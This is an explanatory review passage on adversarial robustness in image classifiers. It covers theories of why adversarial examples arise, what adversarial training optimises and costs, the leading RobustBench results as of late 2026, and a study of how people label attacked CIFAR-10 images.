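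Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that interference may be the main cause. They trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were rarer, the networks stored more of them per dimension and were generally easier to attack. Adversarial training, in turn, reduced the number of features per dimension. For ImageNet classifiers, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, and only indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set, and found that these reconstructed the activity of robust networks more accurately. Strong attacks also raised the average number of active features in the last stage of an ordinary network from 126 to 351.

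Better reconstruction could mean that robust networks have less interference. It could also mean that adversarial training made them drop non-robust features, leaving fewer to store. In that case, lower interference would be a result of robustness, not its cause. The weak-feature model shows that a classifier can be fragile without any interference between unrelated features, since every feature in it predicts the label. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

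### Safer boundaries that training passes over

In the original weak-feature model, making a classifier more robust lowers its accuracy. Training can also produce a fragile boundary when a robust one would be just as accurate. Suppose the strong feature always equals the label and each of the 3,072 weak features always equals 0.05 times the label. For a linear classifier, each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of the label times the input to the weights. That product is the same vector for every example, a 1 followed by 3,072 copies of 0.05, so weights that start at zero keep these proportions throughout training.

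| Classifier | Accuracy | Euclidean distance | Max-norm distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by gradient descent | 100% | 2.9 | 0.056 |
| Strong feature only | 100% | 1 | 1 |

Gradient descent finds the boundary with the largest possible Euclidean margin, but in the max norm that boundary is 18 times closer to the data than the alternative. The training contains no information about which kind of change will matter later. Ilyas and colleagues give another example in which many classifiers are perfectly accurate, ordinary training produces a fragile one, and adversarial training produces one that is accurate and robust.

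In neural networks, the bias of gradient training can reduce robustness even when input changes are measured in the Euclidean norm. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, identified settings in which gradient training produces two-layer ReLU networks that misclassify inputs after small Euclidean changes, although robust networks that label the same training data correctly exist. The starting point and the training method also matter when random initialisation leaves off-manifold weights in the trained network.

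In *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) attribute the instability to the fixed size of the network. They prove that for any fixed ReLU architecture, there are classification problems on which every network with that architecture is either inaccurate or unstable, meaning that arbitrarily small changes to at most two coordinates cause errors. A network of a different size, chosen to suit the data, is both accurate and stable on the same examples. Adversarial training cannot help, because it changes only the weights and the result holds for every setting of them.

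The theorem has little bearing on image classifiers of realistic size. The number of examples it requires is proportional to the product of the layer widths, each plus one, raised to the power 1.5. This is about 32,000 times a constant for one hidden layer of 1,000 units, and 10^45 times the same constant for ten such layers. The theorem also guarantees only very slight stability for the better network, because the guaranteed distance shrinks with the fourth power of the number of examples.

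*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) relates a network's size to its Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which its output can change as the input moves. The result applies when a network with p parameters fits n training examples in d dimensions with error below the level of the label noise. If the inputs come from a distribution with strong concentration of measure, scaled to have a typical length of 1, the Lipschitz constant is at least about √(nd/p), leaving aside constants and logarithms. A smooth fit therefore takes about nd parameters, even though about n can be enough to fit the labels.

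For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million. A ResNet-50 has roughly 25 million parameters, so by the law its Lipschitz constant must be at least about 2.5 if it fits the data. This bound is far too weak to explain why an ordinary network's boundary is often within 0.1 of an image, when two images are typically more than 100 times that distance apart. If d is instead taken to be the intrinsic dimension of the images, about 20, then nd is only about a million, and most modern networks are already large enough. The law gives a reason why robust networks may need to be large, but it does not imply that large networks are smooth.

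### What adversarial training optimises

Ordinary training minimises the average of L(x, y), the loss on image x with correct label y. Adversarial training minimises the average of

max L(x + δ, y),

where the maximum is over all perturbations δ within the limit. A network with a low value must give the right label throughout the neighbourhood of each training image. In the weak-feature model, minimising an ordinary loss gives a linear classifier with over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, provided the weak features are slightly stronger than in the example above. Tsipras and colleagues prove that minimising the adversarial version gives one that relies on the strong feature and is 95% accurate both with and without an attack. In deep networks, the result is the flatter, more distant boundary measured earlier.

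No practical method finds the exact maximum for a deep network. The usual approximation starts from a random perturbation within the limit and takes ten steps of projected gradient descent, each moving every pixel value by up to 2/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a training step with this search takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

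The other cost is clean accuracy. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same design, using a related design where no figure for the same one was available:

| Images and limit | Robust models | Average loss of clean accuracy | Same design only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, max norm 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
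| CIFAR-100, max norm 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, max norm 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |

These averages include models from as early as 2018. Adversarial training can even raise accuracy on unaltered images when there are few training images. Tsipras and colleagues found this most clearly on MNIST, but the advantage disappeared as they added data.

It is unclear how much of the loss of accuracy is unavoidable. It is unavoidable for the distribution in the theorem about weak features, but the classes in standard image datasets are far enough apart that some classifier could be both accurate and robust on them. The loss has also shrunk with larger networks and more data. The best CIFAR-10 model has 93.68% clean accuracy, less than two points below the 95.34% that Bunzel uses as the ordinary baseline for similar networks. But that model was trained on far more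 images, so the comparison understates the loss.

### The best results as of late 2026

That model, trained by Bartoldson and colleagues, also has the highest robust accuracy known for CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit, 73.71%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists it first on the RobustBench leaderboard. Another model adds MeanSparse, an operation that suppresses small variations in the inner features, to this network. According to RobustBench, an attack adapted to MeanSparse lowers that model's robust accuracy from the 75.28% reported earlier to 73.10%, below that of the original network.

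| Images and limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, max norm 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, max norm 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, max norm 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The last three rows are the leading entries in Bunzel's July 2026 comparison. All three use MeanSparse, so adapted attacks might lower their figures too. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and better results may exist elsewhere.

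The CIFAR-10 record required 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times as many as the original training set, and more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of networks, varying their size and the amount and quality of the synthetic data, and fitted formulas to predict how robustness would grow. The formulas predict that robustness will rise slowly and level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 operations, roughly a billion times as many as the record model used.

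Part of the remaining gap comes from the benchmark. Three of the researchers looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that the best model got wrong, and labelled about 64% of them correctly on average. If people got all the other images right, their overall accuracy would be about 90%, close to the predicted plateau. Some of the pictures were hard to recognise even before the attack, but the researchers did about a quarter worse on the altered versions. With GPT-4 as a fourth judge, they classed 727 of the images as invalid because the original label no longer clearly fitted. In 39% of those, the attack had changed the image so that most of the human judges saw the same wrong class as the network.

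The usual assumption that changes of up to 8/255 preserve the true label therefore fails for about 7% of test images when the attack targets a very robust network. Leaving those images out raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.5%, compared with an estimated 96.5% for people. The human figure is probably too high, because the attack was designed to find the network's errors, not people's.
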